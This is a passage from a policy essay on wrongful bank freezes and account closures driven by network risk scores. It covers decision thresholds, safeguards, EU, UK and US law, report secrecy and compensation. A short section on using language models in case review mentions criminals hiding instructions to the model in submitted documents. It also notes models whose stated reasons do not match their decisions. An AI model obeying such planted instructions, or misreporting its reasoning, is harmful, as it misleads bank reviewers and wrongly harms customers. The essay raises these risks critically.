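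A fixed cut-off reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody has stated it. Saunders and colleagues cite a study of problem police officers that used a cut-off of 0.5, which implies that flagging a good officer is as bad as missing a bad one. They also cite the criminologist Richard Berk's view that, in predicting crime, a false alarm probably does less harm than a missed offender. But they warn that this depends on whether the false alarm leads to an offer of help, which does little damage, or to something invasive, which does a great deal.

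The 20 per cent threshold also comes from comparing a freeze only with doing nothing, although the bank could instead hold just the disputed sum. The costs in this table are invented.

| Action | Cost if the person is innocent | Loss prevented if the person is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Hold the disputed sum for a day | $100 | $15,000 |
| Freeze the whole account | $5,000 | $20,000 |

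The hold beats doing nothing when the probability of guilt is above 100 ÷ 15,100, or 0.7 per cent. A freeze costs an innocent person $4,900 more than a hold and prevents only $5,000 more in losses, so it beats the hold only when that probability is above 4,900 ÷ 9,900, or about 49 per cent. Having a gentler option available more than doubles the probability of guilt needed to justify a freeze. The low threshold for holds doesn't justify holding the money of everyone near a mule, because a hold prevents a loss only if there is a suspect payment to stop.

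### Counting the victims' losses

*C*2 should include everything the fraud victim loses. A pensioner robbed of $8,000 may also miss a rent payment, so researchers should follow victims as carefully as they follow people with frozen accounts. Leaving a mule account open also exposes more people to fraud. The staggered trial could measure this harm by comparing fraud losses in the January and July regions, which would also show how delaying the rule affects those losses.

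The amount of money frozen is a poor measure of this benefit, because victims gain only when they get the money back, and in India very little had been returned by late 2025. Thailand has set up a process in which its Anti-Money Laundering Office orders banks to transfer frozen funds to victims within seven days, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The amount paid under such orders would be a better measure.

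Even a refund isn't always a net gain. If the authorities take $5,500 from a mule and return it to the pensioner, an honest person is better off at a criminal's expense. If they take it from Maria, who has already handed over the furniture, they only move the loss from one innocent person to another. An evaluation that counted this refund as money saved would make tracing look more useful the further it followed the money.

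### Harms that money can't express

The same $5,000 loss can inconvenience one person and make another lose their home. Economists can give more weight to losses suffered by poorer people, but someone has to choose the weights, so evaluators should publish the unweighted results as well. They should also report how many people a bank has restricted more than once, because the total number of days without access is the same whether a hundred people lose access for a day each or one person loses it for a hundred days.

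Other harms cannot be given a dollar value without false precision. A person may have to explain to an employer, a landlord or a former spouse why a payment failed, without knowing the reason. Being treated as a thief is an injury even if the bank apologises the next day and nobody loses money. Leaving these harms out would count them as zero, so an evaluation could interview a sample of restricted people and present what they report alongside the financial figures.

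Some of the harm falls on people whose accounts stay open. Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026) reports that the central bank attributed unusually high withdrawals that month to public concern about wider freezes. The Suan Dusit Poll (2025), also conducted that month, found that 38 per cent of respondents were highly concerned that a bank might freeze their account without their knowledge, and 58 per cent were checking their transactions more often. But 62 per cent believed that banks and the government could protect innocent people. A single survey can't show whether the freezes had damaged that trust. Asking the same question regularly, before and after a rule changes, would give better evidence.

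## Safeguards and how well they work

The earliest chance to protect someone like Maria comes when the system calculates her risk score, before any analyst has seen her name. Designers can limit how suspicion spreads through the network in several ways, but launderers can exploit each of them.

| Limit on the score | Who it protects | How a launderer could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after a set number of steps | Customers of a suspect's customers | Add another mule |
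| Weaken suspicion at each step | People far along a chain | Use a longer chain |
| Keep suspicion from passing through hubs | Shoppers at the same supermarket | Send the money through a hub |
| Let old links expire | Someone who once sold a car to a future mule | Wait |
| Ignore small sums | Strangers who receive dust | Split the money |

### Setting the limits

A limit on how far tracing can go works badly if it counts from the theft. In India, the first honest recipient may be at layer 2 or layer 7, so a limit of three layers would let the later mules escape and still catch Maria. It would be better to count from the last account with independent evidence against it, such as one that passed on everything it received within minutes. Tracing could then run through any number of mules and end with the first recipient who looks ordinary, who in Maria's case is Daniel. A thief could exploit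 this by buying and reselling vans, so investigators would still need to be able to extend a trail by hand.

The right amount of decay depends on how quickly the probability of guilt falls with distance. In the example of the mule M with 30 contacts, it fell from 10 per cent at one step to 1 per cent at two. A formula that keeps 80 per cent of the suspicion at each step would give the second-degree contacts 8 per cent, eight times the true figure. A bank could estimate the true rate of decline by investigating a random sample of contacts at each distance. Povše and Hercog's decay rule drastically shortened their list of suspect Bitcoin addresses, but they couldn't check whether it had kept the right ones.

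The evidence is clearest for excluding hubs. In Iwata and colleagues' ownership data, this greatly reduced the number of firms within three steps of an offender. That number shows how many firms a rule would reach, but it does not show how many offenders the rule would miss. A bank can limit missed offenders by continuing to monitor the hubs themselves.

To let links expire gradually, a bank can multiply each one by

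weight = 0.5^(age of the link ÷ half-life)

If a payment's weight halves every six months, a payment from two years ago counts for about 6 per cent as much as a new one. Data retention law is no substitute for this gradual reduction. The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation generally requires banks to delete customers' personal data five years after the relationship ends, so the five years don't start while a customer stays with the bank. Authorities can extend the period by up to five more years.

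Launderers can split money into payments that each fall below a minimum sum. A bank can catch this by adding up everything an account receives from suspect sources over a month, unless the launderer also spreads the money across many recipients.

Safeguards should also limit whose records can raise other people's scores. The EU regulation requires banks that process data on criminal offences to have procedures for distinguishing between allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. A scoring system could use the same distinction and let suspicion spread only from confirmed offenders. In the earlier example, the report on D would not have raised E's score. However, the bank would notice new rings later, because confirming a case can take months.

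### A link as a reason to look

The limits above reduce the number of innocent people a score flags, but can't bring it to zero. A further rule would protect the rest by letting a link start a review but requiring evidence of a person's own conduct before that person is restricted. A bank could enforce this by scoring conduct separately and requiring a minimum on that score as well as on the total.

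In the earlier example, looking for accounts that quickly pass on their incoming money spared nearly all of M's innocent second-degree contacts but missed about two of the nine guilty ones. The Hertha experiment also gives the rule some support, since banks got poor results when they relied completely on an outside network score.

Weak evidence can satisfy the rule, because an analyst who needs "something else" can nearly always find it, perhaps a new account or a payment in round numbers. If half of guilty accounts and 40 per cent of innocent ones receive round-number payments, such a payment raises the odds of guilt by only a quarter. The bank should therefore decide in advance which kinds of conduct count, based on how much more common they are among guilty accounts than innocent ones.

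The rule applies to restrictions on people, so a bank could still hold a sum that it has traced to a theft.

### Holding before freezing

The gentlest intervention is to delay a suspicious payment before the money reaches anyone else. If the pensioner's bank holds the $8,000 while it phones her, and she cancels the payment, there is no trail leading to Daniel and Maria. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay an outgoing payment for up to 72 extra hours if they reasonably suspect fraud. These delays hurt people whose genuine payments are late, such as house buyers.

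Once the money has moved, a bank can hold the disputed sum, ask the customer about it, and freeze the rest of the account only if the answers or the account's history justify it. This prevents the most damaging error, in which a small payment locks up someone's wages. But a real mule can empty the rest of the account while the bank is asking questions. With the invented costs in the last section, that risk was worth taking unless the probability of guilt exceeded about 49 per cent.

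A hold also needs to expire automatically on a set date. Suppose a bank has 1,000 holds in force, 800 of them on innocent people, and its staff can review 300 in a month. If they choose cases at random, 560 innocent people will still be waiting at the end of the month. Automatic expiry would release all of them, along with 140 guilty people. Staff could reduce the 140 by first reviewing the accounts with the most evidence against them beyond their links to other accounts. Automatic expiry would also give the bank a reason to hire more reviewers, which it doesn't have while unreviewed holds continue indefinitely.

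British law already puts some of this pressure on the state, because if the National Crime Agency doesn't answer a bank's request in time, the bank may treat it as granted. If the agency refuses, a judge has to approve any extension of the hold beyond the first 31 days, up to a further 186. India's 2026 procedure and its central bank's rules also set expiry dates, but nobody has yet published figures on how many holds lapse or what happens to the money afterwards.

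### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Human review would catch many of the remaining errors if reviewers made the decision themselves, but experiments in medicine suggest that they may defer to the system. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent.

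Office workers can show the same deference. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. The scores may usually have been right, but clerks also reported having too little time and fearing trouble with their supervisors.

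However, in 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had shown staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information.

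A bank analyst who sees only a network score and a diagram of links is closer to the Polish clerk. Careful review can make a large difference. If 830 of 1,000 flagged account holders are innocent, a reviewer who clears 70 per cent of the innocent and wrongly clears 10 per cent of the guilty will clear 581 innocent people and 17 guilty ones. If the same reviewer approves nine in ten flags unread and checks the rest carefully, only about 58 innocent people are cleared. In both cases the bank can truthfully report that a human approved every restriction.

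Some working methods make real disagreement more likely:

- The reviewer reads the customer's invoices and explanation, and records a provisional view, before seeing the score. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, designs that made people think first reduced overreliance on AI, although people liked those designs least.
- The bank mixes in closed cases in which it knows the customer was innocent, and counts how often each reviewer clears them.
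- Clearing a customer who later turns out to be a mule doesn't count against the reviewer if the reasons were sound at the time.

The last of these matters because reviewers face more pressure to freeze accounts than to release them. An analyst may have to explain to an examiner why they released a money mule's account, but they will probably never hear about Maria again after freezing hers.

### Can language models make review affordable?

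The value of individual review, which banks often treat as too expensive, depends on whose losses they count. Suppose the careful reviewer above takes 90 minutes per case at $60 an hour, so reviewing all 1,000 accounts costs $90,000. If each wrongful freeze costs $5,000, clearing 581 innocent people saves $2.9 million, while wrongly clearing 17 offenders costs $340,000. Society gains about $2.5 million after paying for the review. But if the bank counts only its own $200 profit on each honest customer, it saves $116,200 and loses $430,000 to review costs and wrongly cleared offenders, so it has no financial reason to do the review.

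Language models could make more difference to small, short holds. If a one-day hold costs an innocent person $100, a $90 review is barely worth doing. If a model gathers the file and drafts the questions, and a person then needs only ten minutes, the review's cost falls to perhaps $11. Models can also read a handwritten receipt, or question a stallholder in her own language after the bank's staff have gone home. That would help most in systems like Thailand's, where most requests for release lacked the information officials needed.

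The experiments described earlier suggest that models can already sort alerts usefully, but the models also introduce errors that a hurried reviewer might not notice. A model's stated reasons may not match its decision, as Huyut found in sanctions screening. A summary can leave out the invoice that would have cleared the customer. Criminals can submit forged paperwork or hide instructions to the model in a document. Honest market traders may have no paperwork, and a model that relies on invoices will rate their explanations as weak.

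Another risk is that banks using the same model may all wrongly refuse the same people. If five banks each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of honest applicants, and their errors are independent, all five will refuse about one honest applicant in 3.2 million. If they use the same model on the same file, all five could refuse one in 20.

A bank could keep much of the benefit by letting the model recommend release on its own but requiring a person to assemble the evidence for any restriction. Most of the model's mistakes would then be suspects wrongly released, so the bank should have investigators check a sample of the released cases.

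### European law on automated decisions

The EU has written a version of the human-review safeguard into law. Article 76 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation lets banks base decisions on automated processes, with or without AI, under three conditions. The system may use only data the bank obtained through its customer checks. The bank must ensure "meaningful human intervention" in any decision to refuse or end a relationship, refuse a one-off transaction, or change how closely it checks a customer. The customer must be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion. The regulation is in force, but most of it applies only from 10 July 2027, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile*.

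Article 76 would help Maria if software closed her account. It would help her less if software froze it, because the list of decisions that need human intervention doesn't mention holds or freezes on existing customers. The scope of the exception is also uncertain. It may only prevent her from challenging the report itself, or it may also cover a closure that followed from the report, which would remove the right in many of the relevant cases. Banks have good reason to prefer the broader reading, since revealing a report is unlawful.

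Until 2027, and to some extent afterwards, the main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, whether the machine uses fixed tracing rules or a learned model. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that a human must intervene with real authority, not just formally confirm the decision. The Polish clerks' routine approvals would be hard to defend under this test.

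The EU's Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 of the GDPR in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the firm that receives the score relies on it heavily. A network risk score that analysts almost always follow might count too. But Article 22 allows automated decisions where another law authorises them with suitable safeguards, and a bank could cite anti-money-laundering law.

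The right to an explanation has had some practical effect in lending. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection regulator fined a financial firm €492,000 after software rejected credit card applications and the firm didn't adequately explain why. A lender has no report of suspicion to keep secret, so the fine is weak evidence of whether the right would hold up in a money-laundering case.

The article may also change. EU governments agreed their position on amendments to data protection law on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, so the existing text still applies.

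The EU's AI Act adds little. It gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information* (2025) notes that this right depends on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act. The list includes AI that assesses creditworthiness but expressly excludes AI that detects financial fraud. The Act's preamble also says that financial intelligence units doing administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law shouldn't count as high-risk law enforcement. A customer can therefore have a stronger right to an explanation when AI contributes to the refusal of a loan than when it contributes to the freezing of her wages.

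Clyde & Co gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right, but the European Commission later proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The delay would hardly affect people with frozen accounts, because the exclusion applies whatever the start date.

None of these laws limits how far a score may spread suspicion. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority could set such a limit in its guidelines on monitoring customers. It published a draft on 3 June 2026, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. PayTechLaw's *AMLA Consults on Guidelines for the Ongoing Monitoring of Business Relationships* gives the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected date for the final version.

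### Britain's 90 days and the crime exemption

Britain's rules of April 2026 protect customers against sudden account closure whether a person or a machine made the decision. A bank must give 90 days' notice and reasons, and tell the customer how to complain to the bank and to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms. In its memorandum, HM Treasury expects this to cost the industry £76.1 million over ten years. That is cheap if each year it gives even a few thousand small firms time to find another bank.

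The exemption for suspected crime is broad. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) applies it to any use of the service "in connection with a serious crime", whether or not the account holder knew about the crime. Maria's account received the proceeds of a fraud, so a bank could argue that the exemption applies even if she is plainly honest.

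An earlier draft required the bank to have a reasonable belief, but the Treasury lowered this to suspicion after firms objected that belief would be too hard to establish. The objection had merit, because other financial crime laws also use suspicion, and a bank that had to keep serving a suspected launderer for 90 days could break those laws. But the Treasury could have kept the suspicion standard and applied it to whether the customer knowingly took part.

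Other gaps are easier to miss:

- Customers with contracts from before 28 April 2026 get only two months' notice and no right to reasons under the new rules.
- A bank that can't complete its identity and background checks doesn't have to give notice, so an unanswered request for documents can have the same effect as suspected crime.
- Larger businesses can agree to give up the protection in their contracts.
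- The rules apply to ending a contract, so a bank can freeze an account for weeks without triggering them.

Customers who receive no notice because of the exemption can still complain to the ombudsman, but they may not know they have this right. The Treasury didn't include a formal review in the rules, so any evidence on how often banks rely on the exemption will have to come from the Financial Conduct Authority.

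### American rules about politics

The American reforms deal with a different problem. To carry out President Trump's August 2025 order, the OCC (2026) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a final rule in April 2026 that stops the agencies from pressing banks to close accounts over customers' beliefs or lawful business. The rule also removes reputation risk as a separate category in their supervision, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC issue reputational risk final rule* (2026). The credit union regulator issued a matching rule in June. The Federal Reserve proposed one in February, but it wasn't yet final in mid-2026, according to the law firm Troutman.

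These rules bind regulators rather than banks, and they leave suspicion of crime as a valid reason to close an account. In remarks quoted by Mondaq, the OCC's Jonathan Gould objected to decisions that have nothing to do with financial risk or anti-money-laundering compliance. The new rule would not stop Maria's bank from closing her account over Daniel's payment.

Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026) describes how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved against the nine largest national banks after the OCC reported on their policies. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that limits on the bureau's authority could hinder this effort. Even if the bureau succeeds, its cases would concern discrimination, and a customer who lost an account over a stranger's payment would still have no general right under US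 law to a reason or to human review.

### Why banks stay silent

Secrecy about suspicious activity reports (SARs) weakens nearly every safeguard, because a customer can't rebut a suspicion without knowing what it is. In Britain, a bank employee who tips off a customer can go to prison for up to two years.

The case for secrecy is serious. FinCEN and the banking regulators argue in their 2026 statement that disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from filing and endanger the people who file. If a bank told Daniel's fraudster that it had reported him, he could immediately move the rest of the money and destroy his records. In a network, one warned mule can also warn others who haven't been reported.

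Secrecy about reports also discourages banks from explaining other account closures. If a bank explained every closure except those that followed a report, a customer who got no explanation would know that the bank had filed one. The safest policy is therefore to explain no closures, even those over unpaid fees.

The law doesn't require this. The regulators' statement distinguishes the report from the facts behind it, so a bank may discuss the payments that worried it even if a sensible customer would guess that a report exists. Maria's bank could therefore ask her what Daniel's $5,500 was for, and that question would be enough for her to find the invoice.

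But the statement creates no duty to ask, and guilt by association makes banks more reluctant to volunteer the facts. To explain the problem to Maria, the bank has to draw her attention to Daniel. She may tell him, and he may be a victim of bad luck or a member of the ring. Implying to his suppliers that he is a criminal would also be unfair to him. A neutral question about one payment avoids most of these problems, and each question reveals less if the bank asks such questions routinely.

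Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that American regulators should require these explanations, which they now only permit. This would end the policy of giving no customer an explanation. The requirement would need an exception for active investigations, and the British rules show how easily such an exception can leave the requirement with little effect. A narrower exception could apply only when a police officer asks the bank in writing not to explain, and could expire after, say, 60 days.

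### Protection without full disclosure

The simplest remedy that keeps the report secret is to tell the customer who ordered the restriction, how to reach them and when it will expire. The architects in Kochi spent months trying to get answers from a police force in another state. If the bank made the decision itself, it should say so, because the customer might otherwise waste time contacting the police. Naming an agency does tell a real suspect who is investigating, which could justify delaying the notice by a few days in sensitive cases.

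An independent reviewer with access to the whole file can test a suspicion that the customer isn't allowed to see. The United Nations has an ombudsperson who does this for people on its list of suspected members of Al-Qaida and Islamic State. The ombudsperson gathers information from governments, interviews the person and recommends whether to remove the name. If the recommendation is to remove it, the name comes off the list unless the Security Council's committee unanimously disagrees or refers the matter to the full Council. Dozens of people have come off the list this way, which shows that a reviewer can work with secret evidence and still overturn decisions. It doesn't show how many of the original listings were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to apply.

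The weakness of such a review is that one side must respond without knowing the detailed evidence against it. The ombudsperson reduces this problem by questioning the applicant. A bank ombudsman could similarly ask Maria for all her sales records for May without revealing which sale mattered. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can already accept evidence from a bank in confidence, so Britain wouldn't need a new institution, but the service would need more staff and clear permission to see the reports.

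A basic account limits the damage to customers while their dispute is under review. They might use it to receive wages and pay for rent, electricity and food, with a monthly limit and no transfers to new recipients. This would prevent the kind of eviction that one American customer feared while waiting for a bank to release money. Criminals could still pass small sums through the account, but the bank would be watching it and the limit would cap the loss.

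When a British court freezes an account on suspicion of crime, it can allow payments for reasonable living expenses or to keep a business running. A customer whose bank freezes the account on its own initiative may have no equivalent, and can therefore be worse off than someone whose account a court has frozen.

EU law gives consumers a right to a basic bank account, which the bank may close if the consumer deliberately used it for illegal purposes. Because that test concerns the person's own conduct, it protects innocent contacts much better than Britain's exemption for accounts used in connection with crime. But the right covers only consumers, so it might help Maria run her household but not her shop. And a bank must refuse to open the account if doing so would break anti-money-laundering rules.

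### Warnings shared between banks

A wrongful restriction gets much harder to undo once other banks hear about it. Sidley's *Beyond AML* explains that American banks registered with FinCEN can share monitoring alerts, decisions to close accounts, device data and video footage. Banks may use what they receive to decide whether to open or keep an account, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). The US Treasury strongly encourages them to share. The statute protects banks that follow its conditions from liability for sharing and for not telling the customer about it.

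Sharing information can stop a money mule from opening an account at the next bank. Compliance Alliance's *Heard it Through the FI Portal* raises concerns about how much customer information institutions could begin sharing in the name of fraud prevention. For an innocent customer, the amount shared matters less than whether the recipients treat a copied suspicion as new evidence.

Suppose Maria has a 1 per cent probability of guilt, and one bank's closure of her account makes guilt five times as likely. The odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5 per cent. Two more banks then close her accounts because of the first bank's warning. If a fourth bank counts three independent closures, it multiplies the original odds by five three times and gets 125:99, or 56 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about her since the first closure.

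EU rules let banks exchange customer information through partnerships, but a bank must assess the shared information before acting on it and must not rely on it alone to meet its legal duties (Springlex, *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing*, 2024). If the bank uses the information in deciding to close or refuse an account, its records must state that the information came from a partnership. An auditor could then find the three closures and trace them to one source.

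The regulation also restricts who may pass the information on and allows banks to share the output of AI or other algorithms only after adequate human oversight. Supervisors can require an independent audit of a partnership. These rules look sound, but there is no evidence yet of whether they work. An audit could provide some by reporting how many account closures began with a shared warning.

Banks must record every exchange, so a bank that clears Maria can identify everyone it warned. The GDPR generally requires a firm that corrects someone's data to tell the recipients. But the warning may be accurate, since her account did receive stolen money. She needs the bank to add that it investigated and found no sign that she took part. Warnings could also expire unless renewed, so that they disappear even if nobody corrects them. This would help launderers too, although a bank with good evidence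 could easily renew its warning.

The standard for issuing a warning matters more than the standard for removing it. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, runs a database that many banks check before opening accounts. Before adding a marker against someone, its members are supposed to have evidence strong enough to report that person to the police. The marker can last six years. Receiving a payment from a suspect wouldn't meet that standard without evidence that the recipient knew about the fraud. An alert shared within minutes can't meet it either, so it should expire within days and lead only to a hold on the disputed sum.

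### Compensation

Customers who sue for their losses face a difficult legal standard. In 2006 and 2007, HSBC delayed four transfers for Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, after staff suspected money laundering and reported him. Shah said that the Zimbabwean authorities learned of the suspicion and seized his assets, and he sued for more than $300 million. The High Court in London ruled for the bank in 2012 because its staff had genuinely suspected him, which was enough even if he had done nothing wrong.

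That standard protects bank employees who report in good faith, and they would report much less if every mistaken suspicion could lead to a claim for $300 million. But it leaves the whole loss with the customer. A fixed payment for delay would be a more modest remedy than such a claim. Suppose a bank may hold money for three days without charge and then owes $100 a day if the customer turns out to be innocent. A 14-day freeze would cost it $1,100. Adding this to the $200 of lost profit in the first section's formula would raise the minimum probability of guilt at which freezing saves the bank money from about 1 per cent to 6 per cent. The bank could still act instantly, and the charge would give it a reason to finish the review.

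Banks would respond by clearing some offenders too early, and they might declare fewer customers innocent to avoid paying. Someone other than the bank would therefore have to decide who qualifies. A fund financed by all banks would avoid both problems, but it would remove most of the incentive to be careful, because a careless bank would pay the same as a careful one.

When the police order the hold, the police force that issued the order should pay, because only it can end the delay. Charging the bank would punish it for obeying.
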